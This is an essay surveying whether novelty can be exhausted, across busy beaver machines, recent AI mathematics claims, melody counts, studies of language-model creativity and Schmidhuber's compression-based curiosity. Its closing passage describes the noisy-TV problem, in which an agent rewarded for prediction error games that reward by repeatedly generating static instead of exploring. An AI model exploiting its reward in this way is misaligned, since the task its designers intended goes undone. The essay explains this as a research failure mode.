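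By 30 October 2026, 608 six-state machines remained undecided, counting equivalent machines as one. At least one of them, called Antihydra, looks very hard to decide. It generates a sequence of numbers starting with 8. If a number is even, the machine multiplies it by 3/2. If it is odd, the machine multiplies it by 3, subtracts 1 and halves the result. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60. Antihydra stops only if, at some point, more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones have appeared. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so it almost certainly never stops, but nobody can prove it. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a similar rule.

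Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). They make the prediction partly as a joke, because the field has a history of such forecasts. Radó called the fourth number "entirely hopeless at present" in 1963, and Allen Brady, who proved its value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the fifth.

For some larger number of states, the standard axioms of mathematics, known as Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), are certainly not enough. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records a series of ever smaller machines that search ZF for a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, these machines never stop, but nobody can prove this within ZF. In May 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built a machine of this general kind with 7,910 states. By August 2025 the record was down to 432 states, and four new records between 11 and 21 October 2026 reduced it to 215.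 Two of the four discoverers had help from ChatGPT, and the last three records have formal proofs that people wrote with AI help.

Nobody can use ZF to prove the value of S(215), or of any later busy beaver number. The threshold at which the values become unprovable in ZF may be much lower. Aaronson, in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, asks whether S(20) is already unprovable. After the new bound on S(6) in 2025, he wrote in the comments on his post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he had no idea where the threshold lay but ought to lower his guess.

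A more intelligent mind that accepted only the axioms of ZF could not get past this limit. It would need new axioms, and it would have to judge which to trust. It could not choose them as freely as a composer chooses a key, because a given machine either stops or doesn't, and a badly chosen axiom can give the wrong answer.

### Whether endless truths are worth having

An endless supply of truths could still be as dull as a list of the whole numbers. Most questions about five-state machines are nearly that dull, since the deciders settled all but 13 of more than 181 million machines. Someone who understands how a decider works learns little from seeing it settle ten million more machines.

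Incompleteness guarantees a continuing need for new methods, which is better than an endless supply of similar problems. By Turing's theorem, no fixed collection of methods can settle every halting question, so a mathematician who learned the whole collection would still face questions that need a method outside it. The new method might still be tedious, such as a long list of special cases or an axiom whose only merit is that it settles the question.

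Aaronson thinks the first hundred busy beaver numbers probably encode "a huge portion of all interesting mathematical truth" (quoted in Today Headline's *Mathematicians are chasing a number that may reveal the edge of maths*). Blanchard and colleagues give the example of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A machine with only 25 states stops if, and only if, the conjecture is false. If Aaronson is right, the later numbers could be worth less and less, even though they never run out. But the first hundred would still take anyone a very long time to work out, since there are about 10^520 possible sets of rules for a hundred-state machine.

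In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston argued that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of how they do it. He had learned this early in his career, when he proved a rapid series of results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book. Other mathematicians then left the field because word had spread that he was using up its open problems. Thurston thought that many interesting questions remained, but that his papers had given people results without the way of thinking that produced them.

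In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), Timothy Gowers contrasts mathematicians who mainly aim to solve problems with those who prefer to build and understand theories, and he defends the problem-solvers. He points out that the most important ideas in combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements, are often general principles that people learn from particular proofs and reuse elsewhere, even if nobody has stated them as theorems. So a solved problem can be worth more for its method than for its answer. Its worth then depends on who solves it, because a mind that already knew the method would gain only the answer.

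*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) gives a formal test of when a new concept is worth adding to a language. One condition is that the concept saves space overall. If defining it takes 30 symbols and using it makes each proof 10 symbols shorter, it saves space from the fourth proof on. The other condition is that the concept allows a search of the same length to solve problems it could not solve before.

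This second condition depends on how much searching a mind can do. A mind that could search a billion times further than people would reach many results without the concepts people need. It would still meet short statements with proofs too long for it to find, because no computable function of a theorem's length limits how long its shortest proof can be. The mind's new concepts would have to help with those statements.

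Cao and Yang also describe the difficulty of judging a concept before anyone knows its use, which they call the verifier gap. A proof assistant can quickly check a proof, but it can't assess whether a definition is worth keeping. They cite entropy and the gene as ideas whose value became clear through later theories and technologies. They argue that no current AI system clearly invents concepts and revises its own standards for judging them, though they wrote this in July 2026, before most of the year's largest claims in AI mathematics.

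Mathematics therefore includes both kinds of test described at the start of this report. A proof has to pass a fixed test. A new concept is more like a new style in painting, because mathematicians partly work out what it is good for after they have it.

### What AI has solved

AI systems have now solved much of the mathematics that people set to test them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI tried its model on more open problems after scores on the company's existing maths benchmarks had little room left to rise.

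Claims that AI has solved open problems need more care. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, corrected him. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

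A year later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI made much larger claims when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the independent mathematicians who advised on the release had not endorsed the findings. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal Lean proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

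The table below covers other major claims from September to December 2026. The details come mainly from two Hindustan Times articles, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* and *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, and Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026).

| Date | Claim | Checks reported |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | An OpenAI model solves a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow | Lean accepted the code, but a Cambridge-led team found that it doesn't match the paper. The team's leader thinks the code probably does contain a solution |
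| 26 October | An OpenAI model proves the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI released the output for experts to study |
| 26 October | An OpenAI model proves that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, is mathematically sound | OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examine it |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of primes | A Lean version exists. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said he was 98 or 99% certain it was right |
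| 20 November | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster show that a calm fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force | The proof depends on a numerical certificate that the authors had not yet released |
| December | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon proves that eight smaller copies of any three-dimensional convex body are enough to cover it | Another system based on the same model wrote a Lean version |
| December | Claude proves a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant about the difficulty of algebraic computation | None reported |

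Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the intended problem. When Hindustan Times reported the two November proofs, nobody outside the teams had said they had made this check.

Some of these proofs also leave people without an explanation. Alpöge wrote that he was not yet expert in the parts of the argument that Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems but couldn't understand it. Something similar happened with foliations, on a much smaller scale. People now have years of work ahead to understand results that may already be correct, though a mind that understood each proof as soon as it found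 it would have no such backlog.

### Whether the supply is shrinking

OpenAI's saturated benchmarks show that AI has become much better at the kinds of problem they contain. They don't show whether mathematics is running out of problems, because each benchmark is a fixed list.

OpenAI's release is slightly better evidence, because its model worked on a wide range of open problems. The company published 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 problems, and some manuscripts cover the same problem. Since it published only results it judged significant, this suggests that most of the problems yielded no such result. The model also worked only on problems that people had already posed.

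Solutions have also led to new questions. Computer scientists had long assumed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems, was true. Genewein and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic both have candidate proofs that it is false. If it is, researchers will have to ask again how quickly computers could do many other tasks. Similarly, the busy beaver community found Antihydra soon after it determined the fifth busy beaver number. According to BusyBeaverWiki's report for August 2026, the community settled 65 six-state machines that month, and mxdys added two problems to its collection of puzzles drawn from such machines.

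So far people have posed most of the problems that AI has solved. According to Nakanune.ru, Alexei Khokhlov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, thinks nobody yet knows whether AI can formulate scientific problems independently. A system from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge has begun to formulate problems. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) describes how the system simulated six-state machines, looked for patterns, proposed rules and proved them in Lean. It found rules that describe the behaviour of 11 machines but don't settle whether they stop. Each machine now has a short arithmetical question associated with it that nobody had stated before, although people had chosen the subject and the kind of pattern to look for.

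Good problems could still become scarcer for a while. AI can now attempt thousands of open questions in one evaluation, and mathematicians took decades to learn which of those questions mattered. Finding questions worth asking could then become the bottleneck, and that is closer to creative work than checking an answer is.

### Whether knowledge can be finished

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that every solution raises new problems, so people will always be near the beginning, however much they learn. The science journalist John Horgan argues nearly the opposite in *The End of Science* (1996). He claims that scientists have already made most of the great fundamental discoveries, such as evolution, the structure of DNA, relativity and quantum mechanics. In his view, later researchers will mainly fill in details and apply what they know, or speculate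 about matters nobody can test.

Kaarel Hänni goes further than Deutsch in *thinking (ever better) will continue* by rejecting the picture of history as a period of working things out followed by a period of enjoying the results. He argues that most of what advanced minds do and enjoy is thinking. He considers "how should one think?" to be an infinite problem, and says that mathematics doesn't seem to be running out of interesting problems. The asymmetry claim requires that solving problems and enjoying life become separate activities, and if Hänni is right, they won't.

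Hänni offers this as a judgement, not a proof, and he allows that a burst of progress could be followed by a much longer period of slower growth. In mathematics, incompleteness supports part of his view, because every theorem-proving program has a better successor. But the successor may be better by only one dull theorem. Neither incompleteness nor Deutsch's argument shows that the new problems will be as important as the old ones.

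Horgan's view is more plausible for physics than for mathematics. Physicists have one observable universe to explain, and its basic laws may fit on a few pages. If they found and confirmed those laws, that part of their work would be over. Mathematicians can study any rules they like, and by Gödel's theorem no fixed set of axioms is enough to settle all their questions. The two subjects can differ even on the same topic. Many physicists have little interest in a proof that Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound, because its predictions already match their measurements, but for mathematicians finding that proof has been one of the great open problems.

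Physics could also stop before it is finished. A 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion points out that nobody can understand what they can't measure, and that a tiny measurement error soon ruins a prediction in a chaotic system. Even a brilliant physicist may have to wait for a larger telescope or a particle accelerator that nobody can afford to build. Mathematicians can often carry on without new data, although a long calculation still takes time and energy.

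Even with a complete set of physical laws, we would still have to find out what they allow. The rules of any five-state Turing machine fit on one line, yet people took more than sixty years to work out what all those machines do. Similar work could remain in chemistry, biology and engineering, though Horgan would count much of it as filling in details.

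## Music: whether a finite stock of combinations runs out

Composers work with a small set of notes, and in 1826, during a period of depression, the 20-year-old philosopher John Stuart Mill worried that they would soon use up everything worth writing. He describes the worry in his *Autobiography* (1873), in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Niente* (2012). He compares himself to the philosophers of Laputa in *Gulliver's Travels*, who feared that the sun would burn out.

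Magnus (2022), in *Interlude*, uses the passage to introduce the idea that all the great works of music may one day exist, or may exist already. Mill's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An octave has only a few notes.
2. Composers can combine them in only a limited number of ways.
3. Only a small proportion of these combinations are beautiful.
4. Composers have already found most of the beautiful ones.

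Mill concluded that there was no room for "a long succession of Mozarts and Webers".

The number of combinations is limited only if pieces have a maximum length. Seven notes can make endlessly many tunes if the tunes can keep getting longer, just as ten digits can make endlessly many numbers. Some maximum is reasonable for human listeners, who have limited time and memory, but a mind with a better memory could follow longer pieces.

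The claim that composers had already found most of the beautiful combinations was wrong in 1826, since Verdi, Wagner, Debussy and Duke Ellington all came later. But this doesn't show that the claim will always be wrong, so the size of the stock is worth estimating.

### Counting the melodies

The lawyer and musician Damien Riehl and the programmer Noah Rubin wrote a program that generates every melody of 12 notes drawn from 8 pitches. They put the results in the public domain to help songwriters who face lawsuits over similar tunes. Each of the 12 notes can be any of the 8 pitches, so there are 8^12 melodies, or 68,719,476,736. According to Input's *Algorithm found every possible pop melody*, the program produced 300,000 melodies a second. At that rate, generating the whole set takes less than three days.

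Damien Riehl's website, *471 billion melodies*, describes the enlarged catalogue as effectively every melody that anyone has written or ever can write. This is a big exaggeration, because the same 8 pitches allow about 550 billion melodies of 13 notes alone, more than the catalogue holds. Input points out that the original set also left out other pitches and rhythms.

The total grows very quickly as composers get more to choose from:

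| What the composer can choose | Number of possible pieces |
|---|---|
| 12 notes from 8 pitches | about 7 × 10^10 |
| The same, with four possible lengths for each note | about 10^18 |
| The same, with 24 notes | about 10^36 |
| Four voices, each with its own line of this kind | about 3 × 10^144 |
| The same, with a choice of ten instruments for each voice | about 3 × 10^148 |

Timbre, the quality that makes a flute sound different from a violin, adds far more possibilities than a choice of ten instruments, since a synthesiser can produce sounds between any two of them. The compact disc format gives an upper limit on the number of possible recordings, with timbre included. It uses about 1.4 million bits for each second of stereo sound, so the number of different three-minute recordings has about 76 million digits. These recordings include every three-minute performance that anyone will ever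 give, at CD quality.

These numbers are all finite, but how long it would take to hear every melody depends on the listener. At five seconds each, a person would need about 11,000 years to hear Riehl and Rubin's original set. A mind that listened a million times faster would finish in four days. If the melodies were twice as long, the same mind would need about 1.5 billion years.

Some musical resources do run short. In a Gresham College lecture that takes musical exhaustion seriously, Mermikides (2024) gives the example of metal guitarists, who have tuned their instruments lower and lower until they compete with the bass guitar. They can't continue for long, because people don't hear notes below about 20 vibrations a second. But a guitarist who has reached the lowest useful pitch can still change the rhythm.

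### Why a huge number proves little

Hutter's library of all possible books resembles the one in Jorge Luis Borges's story *The Library of Babel* (1941). Every book in Borges's library has 410 pages, with 40 lines per page and about 80 characters per line, and the alphabet has 25 symbols, including the space. That makes about 10^1,834,097 books. The librarians spend their lives searching for one that makes sense.

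Even the readable books would mostly be near-copies of one another. For any book in the library, there are more than 31 million others that differ from it by a single character. Similarly, most of the possible recordings that would fit on a compact disc are hiss, and every good one has an enormous number of copies with a faint click somewhere.

Having a complete set of melodies doesn't save a composer any work. In Riehl and Rubin's original set, identifying a melody by its number takes 36 bits, the same as writing out its 12 notes at 3 bits each. The composer still has to choose which melody is worth hearing.

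One way to improve the count would be to leave out worthless pieces, but Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, is the wrong measure for this. It gives a low score to a thousand repetitions of middle C, which a very short program can produce. But it gives the highest scores to noise, because a thousand notes chosen by rolling dice almost certainly have no program much shorter than a list of the notes.

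The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a different measure, logical depth, in the 1980s. It uses the running time of a program about as long as the shortest one, rather than the shortest program's length. Noise has little depth, because its shortest program just prints the notes.

| A thousand notes | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|
| Middle C repeated | Low | Low |
| Notes chosen by dice | High | Low |
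| Notes that follow from a few rules, but only after a very long calculation | Low | High |

Bennett thought of depth as the work that a message saves its recipient. A table of the moon's positions is useful because the reader doesn't have to repeat the calculations. A symphony might be valuable in a similar way if it contains the results of many years of trial and error.

Depth rules out two kinds of worthless music, but it doesn't identify the good music among the rest. A deep piece can still be horrible to listen to, since a computer could run for a century and then print notes that sound random. A lullaby can be lovely without much depth. And a mind that could easily do the calculation behind a deep piece would save little by receiving the result.

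### What the listener can tell apart

A listener who can't tell two pieces apart gains nothing from hearing the second. Suppose someone notices only whether each note is higher than, lower than or the same as the one before. A 12-note melody has 11 such steps, so this listener can distinguish at most 3^11, or 177,147, melodies. The rest of the 68.7 billion melodies in Riehl and Rubin's original set would sound like repeats to them.

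A listener with a finer ear can tell more melodies apart. If she can distinguish 24 pitches in an octave, twice as many as a piano has, she can hear about 4 × 10^16 different 12-note melodies within that octave. A more intelligent mind might therefore have a larger supply of music than people do, because it could hear differences that they miss.

Taste further reduces the number of pieces. People can easily tell two random sequences of notes apart, but few would want to hear a second after the first. A more intelligent mind might also notice what a thousand pieces have in common and tire of them sooner. Schmidhuber's model of a curious learner formalizes this possibility. Greater intelligence could therefore increase the number of pieces a listener can tell apart while reducing the number worth hearing.

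Mill also worried about more than individual tunes. He wanted composers to keep finding "entirely new and surpassingly rich veins of musical beauty", which sounds more like Boden's changes of style than new melodies within an old style. Counting note sequences can't settle whether composers will keep finding them, but the history of the arts gives some evidence.

### Whether the arts have run dry

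The music theorist Leonard Meyer predicted in *Music, the Arts, and Ideas* (1967) that the arts were entering a long period in which many styles would exist side by side. The arts would still change a great deal, but no style would replace the others and no overall direction would emerge. If Meyer was right, composers can keep writing new works indefinitely, even if Mill's new veins become rare or matter less.

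The psychologist Colin Martindale thought that artists were under constant pressure to be more surprising than their predecessors. In *The Clockwork Muse* (1990), he argued that they respond first by pushing an existing style further, then by changing the style when that becomes too difficult. To test this, he had a computer count different types of word in samples of British poetry from more than six centuries. Dreamlike and sensory language tended to increase while a style lasted and to fall when a new one took over, and the poems became less predictable over the whole period.

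Martindale's cycles suggest that poets exhaust a style and then move to a new one, without exhausting poetry itself. But if each new style has to be more surprising than the last, readers may eventually be unable or unwilling to follow. That limit would come from the audience, and a different kind of mind might not share it.

Dean Keith Simonton found a similar trend in classical music. In a 1984 study, he used a computer to analyse the openings of 15,618 themes by 479 composers. A theme counted as original if the steps between its first six notes were rare in the collection. Originality in this sense rose unevenly over the centuries. Composers may have used up the common openings, as Mill feared, but they may also have become freer to use notes their predecessors would have considered mistakes.

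Studies of pop music have produced conflicting results. Joan Serrà and colleagues, in *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music* (2012), analysed 464,411 recordings from 1955 to 2010. They found that the range of timbres narrowed, transitions between groups of notes became less varied, and recordings became louder.

In *The evolution of popular music* (2015), Matthias Mauch and colleagues found no such steady decline. They analysed 30-second clips of about 17,000 songs from the US singles chart between 1960 and 2010. Variety fell to a low point in the mid-1980s and then recovered. They also found bursts of rapid change around 1964, 1983 and 1991, the last coinciding with the rise of rap in the charts.

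The two teams used different collections and different measures of variety, so both could be right. Neither measured how much music remained unwritten. A songwriter may use the same four chords as everybody else because audiences like them, even though other chords are still available. The growth of rap suggests that the supply of melodies may matter little, since rappers can make new music with hardly any melody.

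### Sameness in language models

Researchers can test variety more directly with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, by asking many models the same question and comparing the answers. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, asked models and 102 people for creative uses of a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. The main comparison used seven models from different companies.

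The individual answers were about equally original, with average scores of 0.711 for the models and 0.696 for the people. But the models' answers were much more alike. On a scale where 0 means that two sets of answers have the same meaning, the average difference was 0.459 between models and 0.738 between people. Telling the models to be as bold and original as possible raised their average only to 0.576. The gap was smaller but still clear when the researchers compared only one-word answers (0.708 for models and 0.850 for people). *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026) is a later version of this research.

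People who use the models can also produce similar ideas. Axios' *Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas overlapped with others.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Across 100 open-ended requests, the average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports the same general pattern for 23 models in 13 languages.

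The high similarity scores are less striking than they look. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. They found that even answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

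Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may just be repeating a human habit. The team began collecting answers from people online to test this, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

The results also suggest that the models can produce more metaphors than they usually do. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers. Some models replied with a list of several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in such lists. When a model gave a single metaphor, it was nearly always the river.

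Part of the sameness may come from the way researchers ask. Each of the 50 requests started a new conversation, so the model couldn't see its earlier answers. A person who couldn't remember their earlier answers might repeat themselves too. But Wenger and Kenett's comparison with humans is strong evidence that different companies' models resemble one another more than people do, and starting a new conversation each time can't explain that.

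### Whether larger models stop improving

*Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). Each model was asked 700 times to list ten words with meanings as different as possible. Larger models generally scored higher, but the gains shrank with size, both on this task and when the models wrote film plots. The sizes of the commercial models were estimates, but leaving out the models from OpenAI and Anthropic didn't change the pattern.

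This is weak evidence of a ceiling on creativity. A vocabulary is finite, so some list of ten words has the highest possible score. Gains on a test like this must eventually stop, even if the models keep improving at writing novels.

Like Kolmogorov complexity, the test rewards noise. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) shows that random choices can distort the scores, and proposes a version in which the words must also be appropriate to a given cue. On that version, larger models tend to give more appropriate but less novel answers. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) found that none of the creativity tests it examined predicted how varied a model's output was.

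Models still seem to do worse than the most creative people on some tests. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people on the ten-word task, and the best models beat the human average. But they remained well behind highly creative individuals, according to the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*. In another study, only 0.28% of AI responses reached the level of the top 10% of human ones, according to the University of Essex's *Study shows AI creativity may have peaked* (2025). These gaps concern particular models, some now several generations old, and the top human scores on the same tests show that higher scores are possible.

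### Cropley's mathematical limit

In *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, claims to have calculated an upper limit on the creativity of language models. Dolan (2025) explains the calculation in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. After "The cat sat on the", for example, "mat" fits well but is unsurprising, while "red wrench" is surprising but makes little sense.

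Cropley defines creativity as effectiveness multiplied by novelty, each on a scale from 0 to 1. He assumes that a word's novelty is 1 minus its effectiveness. If effectiveness is E, creativity is therefore

E × (1 − E)

A word with an effectiveness of 0.9 scores 0.09, and one with an effectiveness of 0.5 scores 0.25, the maximum. Cropley places 0.25 at the boundary between amateur and professional creativity.

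The arithmetic is correct, but the limit comes entirely from the assumption that novelty and effectiveness are exact opposites. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) found a correlation of −0.49 between the originality and usefulness of models' answers, whereas Cropley's formula requires −1. Some answers can therefore be both more original and more useful than others.

A series of likely words can also make an unlikely work. If a model writes 20 words, each with a probability of one half, the chance of that exact sequence is less than one in a million. Human writers such as Jane Austen mostly use likely words too, and that doesn't make their novels unoriginal. If the formula limited everyone who chose familiar words in sensible places, it would limit these writers as well.

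The recent AI proofs in mathematics are a more direct counterexample. A correct proof of an open conjecture is new to everyone, and it is completely effective because it settles the question. Some of these proofs still need independent checking, but if even one of the important ones is correct, Cropley is wrong that a language model will never produce "something truly original and effective" (quoted in University of South Australia, 2025).

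Even if Cropley's formula were right, it would limit only systems that choose their words in this way. He says that an AI with a new architecture might reach expert level, and he thinks some people already do.

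## Schmidhuber's curious learner: when novelty stops being interesting

A song can seem shapeless at first, gripping over the next few listens, and tiresome by the fiftieth. The recording is the same each time, so the listener must have changed. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) argues that a pattern interests a learner only while the learner is getting better at compressing it, which means describing it in fewer bits. Schmidhuber applies this idea to babies, mathematicians, composers, comedians and machines.

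Science has the clearest examples of compression. Someone recording the paths of falling apples could write down every measurement, but it would be much shorter to write down Newton's law of gravity and a few numbers for each apple. Einstein's general relativity shortens the record further by accounting for some small deviations from Newton's predictions.

### Interest as bits saved

Schmidhuber's learner has two parts. A compressor keeps looking for shorter descriptions of everything the learner has observed so far. A controller chooses what to do next, and gets a reward whenever the compressor improves:

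reward = L(old) − L(new)

L(old) is the number of bits the old compressor needs to describe the learner's record, and L(new) is the number the improved compressor needs for the same record.

Suppose a learner watches three lamps for 1,000 seconds and notes every second whether each one is on or off. Without compression, the notes on each lamp take 1,000 bits. The first lamp is always off, and the second goes on and off at random. The third follows three rules, which the learner discovers one at a time:

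1. The lamp is off in every even-numbered second.
2. The remaining notes come in identical pairs.
3. With one note kept from each pair, the same block of 50 notes repeats over and over.

If each rule takes 20 bits to write down, the first rule cuts the description to 520 bits (500 remaining notes plus the rule). The second cuts it to 290, and the third to 110.

| Stage | Lamp that is always off | Random lamp | Patterned lamp | Reward from patterned lamp |
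|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | |
| After rule 1 | 20 | 1,000 | 520 | 480 |
| After rule 2 | 20 | 1,000 | 290 | 230 |
| After rule 3 | 20 | 1,000 | 110 | 180 |
| Later | 20 | 1,000 | 110 | 0 |

The learner gets no reward from the first lamp because it already knows how to describe something that never changes. A learner that had never met repetition would get one large reward for noticing it, then nothing. The random lamp gives no reward either, because there is no rule to find. Schmidhuber's own examples are a dark room and a screen of white noise. In standard information theory the noise is highly surprising, but he rejects that notion of surprise because nobody can learn anything from the noise.

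The old and new compressors must be compared on the same record. If the learner discovered the first rule while watching the random lamp for another 1,000 seconds, its notes would be longer than before, and comparing the two totals would hide the discovery.

### Why a fixed record holds a limited amount of interest

The rewards from the patterned lamp add up to 890 bits, which is the starting length of 1,000 minus the final length of 110. The lengths in between cancel out:

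(1,000 − 520) + (520 − 290) + (290 − 110) = 1,000 − 110

The same cancellation happens for any fixed record. The final length can't be less than the record's Kolmogorov complexity K, so

total reward ≤ L(start) − K

Schmidhuber names the shortest program as the ultimate limit on compression, and the bound on total reward follows from his definitions. A learner can't keep earning reward from a finite record forever by improving its compression in smaller and smaller steps, because each improvement saves at least one bit. The patterned lamp therefore allows at most 890 improvements.

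Forgetting a rule doesn't increase the learner's total reward. A learner who lost the third rule would need 290 bits again, a reward of −180, and rediscovering the rule would only cancel that loss.

Schmidhuber also considers a version of the measure in which halving a program's running time counts as much as saving one bit. A learner could then gain about ten more bits by finding a program that does the same job a thousand times faster. But no program can finish in less than one step, so the total is still finite.

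Many learners will stop well short of the bound. The first million decimal digits of π take about 3.3 million bits to write out. A learner who only looks for statistical patterns will find them as boring as the random lamp. But a very short program computes all of them, and a learner who found it would be rewarded for saving nearly all 3.3 million bits. Since nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, a bored learner usually can't be sure there's nothing left to find.

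### Making something new to learn

A learner can therefore stay interested forever only if it keeps getting new data that it can still learn from. More data from the same source may not be enough. The patterned lamp could flash for a billion years, but a learner who knew its rules would predict every flash.

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette make a similar point about AI systems in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022). An agent can learn nothing more from a fixed environment it has already mastered, and very little from one far beyond its abilities. They argue that it has to keep finding challenges at the edge of what it can do, outside any fixed dataset or simulator. Faster thinking could make the shortage of things to learn worse. Hutter notes that if a mind speeds up and its surroundings don't, it receives less information for each hour of its own thinking time.

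In principle, learnable data never run out. No compressor can shorten every million-bit record, because there are fewer short descriptions than records. So for any compressor there is a first million-bit record, in numerical order, that it fails to shorten. That record looks like noise to the learner, yet it can be described briefly by the phrase "the first million-bit record that this compressor can't shorten" together with the compressor's code. A learner who discovered this would save nearly a million bits. The improved compressor would have its own first failure, and so on, although the records would have to get longer as the code grew.

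This resembles the argument that every set of axioms leaves some truth unproved, and it has the same weakness. The regularity exists, but it seems extremely dull, and finding it could require testing an astronomical number of records.

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, describes a more practical way for a learner to supply itself. PowerPlay begins with a problem solver that can do very little, and searches for a new task together with a change to the solver. It accepts the first pair that meets three conditions:

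- The old solver can't do the new task.
- The changed solver can.
- The changed solver can still do every earlier task.

PowerPlay then repeats the search from the changed solver. It tries candidates under a time limit and doubles the limit whenever they all fail, so it tends to find tasks that are quick to invent, solve and check. If the solver can already copy any row of digits, for instance, copying a different row doesn't count as new, but reversing one might. Doing an old task faster or with less code can also count as new.

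PowerPlay could invent trivial tasks by storing each answer in an unused part of its memory, but Schmidhuber says this ends when the memory is full, if not sooner, because the solver then has to use the same code for several tasks. He expects new tasks to become harder to find, much as adults find it harder than babies to learn truly new behaviour.

With a fixed amount of memory, PowerPlay must eventually stop. Each solver fails at a task that all its successors can do, so the system never returns to an old solver. A fixed memory allows only finitely many different solvers, so the system eventually runs out of new ones. Their number is far too large for this limit to matter in practice, but an endless run would need more and more memory.

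Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *First Experiments with PowerPlay*, tested the idea on small neural networks. In one experiment, the network had to label points in a square as 0 or 1. Each new task was to change its answer for some point without changing its answers for the earlier points. The boundary between the two labels started as a straight line and became increasingly crooked.

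In the other experiment, a network moved a small window around a photograph of the city of Lugano. A typical task was to move the window in some new way, then stop in a particular internal state that the network could reproduce later. In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the network learned 340 tasks. Only 67 were new skills, and the other 273 made the network simpler or more efficient. The network had 1,120 connections, but a new skill changed only 2.9 of them on average, so the network mostly reused what it already had.

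The photograph never changed, so all the novelty came from what the network did with it. That is mildly encouraging for a mind that has to create its own novelty, but the skills were short sequences of at most 27 steps, and the researchers didn't test whether they helped with any externally set task.

PowerPlay also has a looser standard for novelty than the compression reward. In the labelling experiment, the new labels were the opposite of the network's current answers, so the network was learning a growing list of exceptions with no underlying pattern, which Schmidhuber's lamp-watcher would find boring.

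### Curious machines and the screen of noise

Schmidhuber built his first curious systems in 1990. They used a network to predict what they would observe next, and they earned a reward whenever the prediction was wrong. He assumed that a large error meant there was something to learn. But noise produces large errors forever, so such a system can get stuck watching it. In 1991 he changed the reward to depend on how much the predictor improved.

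Many later researchers went back to rewarding some form of prediction error, because it is easy to measure. They ran into the same failure, usually called the noisy-TV problem after a 2018 paper by Burda and colleagues. In one version, the agent has a remote control and can fill the screen with static at any time. An agent rewarded for prediction error may then stop exploring and keep pressing the button.

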